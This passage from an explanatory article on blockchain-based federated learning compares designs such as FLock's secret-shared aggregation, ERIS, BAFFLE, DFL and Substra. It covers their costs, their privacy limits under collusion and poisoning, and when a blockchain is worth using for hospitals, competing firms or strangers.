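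Reducing updates to signs makes the calculation simple enough for secret sharing and stops attackers from sending huge values. It doesn't help against an attacker whose signs mostly agree with the majority. In the main test, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, attackers sent only random noise. Accuracy fluctuated more when they made up 30% or 40% of clients, but it stayed comparable to the accuracy of a rival method whose server needs its own clean dataset to decide which clients to trust.

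With 25 aggregators and 100 clients, one round for ResNet-20, an image model with about 273,000 parameters, took about 120 seconds and used 5.8 gigabytes of communication. The 100 plain updates would total about 0.11 gigabytes. With seven aggregators, a round took 43 seconds and used 1.5 gigabytes. Chen, Dong and colleagues measured this on one machine that imitated a network with a 4-millisecond delay, much shorter than delays between continents.

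The privacy guarantee assumes that the aggregators follow the protocol and that not too many of them pool their shares. With 25 aggregators, multiplying shares works only if any 13 of them can reconstruct a client's signs, so 13 colluders could always read them. In an open network, one person could run 13 aggregators. The protocol also pays clients by score through a smart contract. On a public blockchain, everyone could see that a clinic with unusual patients had a low score, even though its update stayed hidden.

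Splitting updates also works without a blockchain. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2026) describes ERIS, which sends a different part of every update to each of several aggregators, so none sees a whole one. The result is mathematically the same as federated averaging. Privacy weakens if aggregators collude, and ERIS does not yet address poisoning.

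### What the chain itself costs

Designs that put whole models on the chain need the most storage. The larger of McMahan and colleagues' digit-reading networks takes up 6.65 megabytes, so ten updates a round for 100 rounds would fill 6.65 gigabytes on every node. Storing only the hashes of those updates would take 32 kilobytes. *LiFeChain* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares nine earlier designs, which range from storing full models on the chain to storing signatures and the addresses of files kept elsewhere. Hashes can show whether somebody has altered a file, but they can't recover one that its holder has deleted or refuses to share.

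A blockchain also adds delay. *DFL* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2023) notes that producing a block usually takes more than ten seconds. It also cites BAFFLE, which stores models on the chain in chunks and used more than 100 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computing and storage. BAFFLE ran on a private network, where gas need not cost money, but the same amount would cost about $1,400 on public Ethereum at the October 2024 prices that Chen, Dong and colleagues use. Their protocol costs about $6.76 with 25 aggregators because it uses a state channel, in which the aggregators lock up money on Ethereum, settle every round among themselves and return to the chain only to close the channel.

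The table shows how the designers obtained their figures.

| System | Setup | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biscotti | 200 participants on 20 rented machines | 267 minutes for 100 rounds, compared with 21 for ordinary federated learning |
| BAFFLE | 16 to 128 nodes on a private Ethereum network | 2,000 to 11,000 seconds on blockchain work, 70 to 90 on training |
| DFL | 2 to 4 connected nodes | About 200 seconds of processor time on blockchain work, 2,000 to 2,500 on machine learning |
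| FLock protocol | 25 aggregators and 100 clients on one machine, simulated network | 120 seconds per round |
| FWeb3 | 21 rented computers, public test network | 32 seconds of blockchain transactions in a 153-second round |

These are all experiments, not services with paying users. Tian and colleagues' comparison with BAFFLE also mixes processor time with elapsed time. Their system has low overhead because it gives up the single shared record. Each node keeps its own chain, which its neighbours sign, and ends up with its own version of the model. Tian and colleagues tested attacks in a simulation of ten nodes that left out the blockchain and network delays. There, their reputation rule stopped random models when every node had similar data, but not when the data were uneven.

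### Does federated learning need a blockchain?

Gabrielli and colleagues argue that a blockchain should be optional, and used only when simpler methods can't meet a concrete need such as auditing, accountability or payment. Participants can already train models and exchange them directly. A blockchain adds delay, storage and energy use, and its permanence conflicts with the right to erasure. The survey by Gabrielli and colleagues found that the blockchain-based designs among its 35 selected papers came mostly from 2019 to 2022, while work on decentralised learning without a blockchain continued to grow. This is weak evidence of a decline in blockchain-based designs, because the selection leaves out many later ones, including FedBlock and LiteChain.

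Defenders reply that relying on a central server is often worse. *Fantastyc* (2024) points out that a reliable and powerful central server may not always be available or desirable. Chen, Deng and colleagues add that whoever takes over a server can rewrite its audit records. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust and Privacy in Distributed Networks*, emphasise traceability, a record of where models and data came from that helps to hold participants responsible.

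Audit records are a weaker reason to use a blockchain than they seem. A server can sign a hash of its records after every round and send it to all participants, as SettleFL's aggregator does with its table of rewards. If the server later changes an old entry, participants can prove it with the signed hashes. Unlike a single server that signs its records, a blockchain keeps running if one operator stops, and it can hold money that no single party controls. Whether these advantages justify using a blockchain depends on who the participants are.

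Hospitals that know one another have contracts, regulators and courts. They can agree on a server, hide updates from it with secure aggregation and expel a member that cheats. If no hospital will accept another as operator, a permissioned ledger is a reasonable compromise. EDPB (2026) notes that a permissioned blockchain makes it easier to allocate responsibilities under data protection law. Owkin's *federated learning in healthcare building trust through traceability* describes HealthChain, in which hospitals trained models to predict breast cancer outcomes using Owkin's Substra software, which ran on a permissioned ledger.

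**Companies that compete** have better reasons to distrust an operator. MELLODDY, which also used Owkin's software, brought together ten drug companies. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) reports that in three years it trained models on data about more than 20 million molecules. The project's ledger stored non-sensitive metadata for coordinating and tracing the work, according to Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A*, and held no models. A central service could have stored the same metadata, but the companies would have had to trust its operator not to change it.

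Substra later dropped the ledger. The component that ran it, *hlf-k8s*, has been a read-only archive since February 2024, and the next version of the documentation, listed in Substra's *Releases*, no longer mentions the ledger-based mode. In its standalone mode, Substra keeps its records in an ordinary database. Substra's developers evidently didn't consider the ledger essential, though this doesn't prove that it failed MELLODDY, which had finished by then.

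**Strangers on the internet** have the strongest case for a blockchain. They share no legal contract, may live in different countries and often don't know each other's names, so a deposit or payment held by a smart contract can replace the agreement they lack. Bittensor's participants are in this position, but they train mostly on public text, so it matters little that others can see their updates. If strangers trained on private records, anyone could join as a validator or aggregator to read their updates, and they would have nobody to sue.
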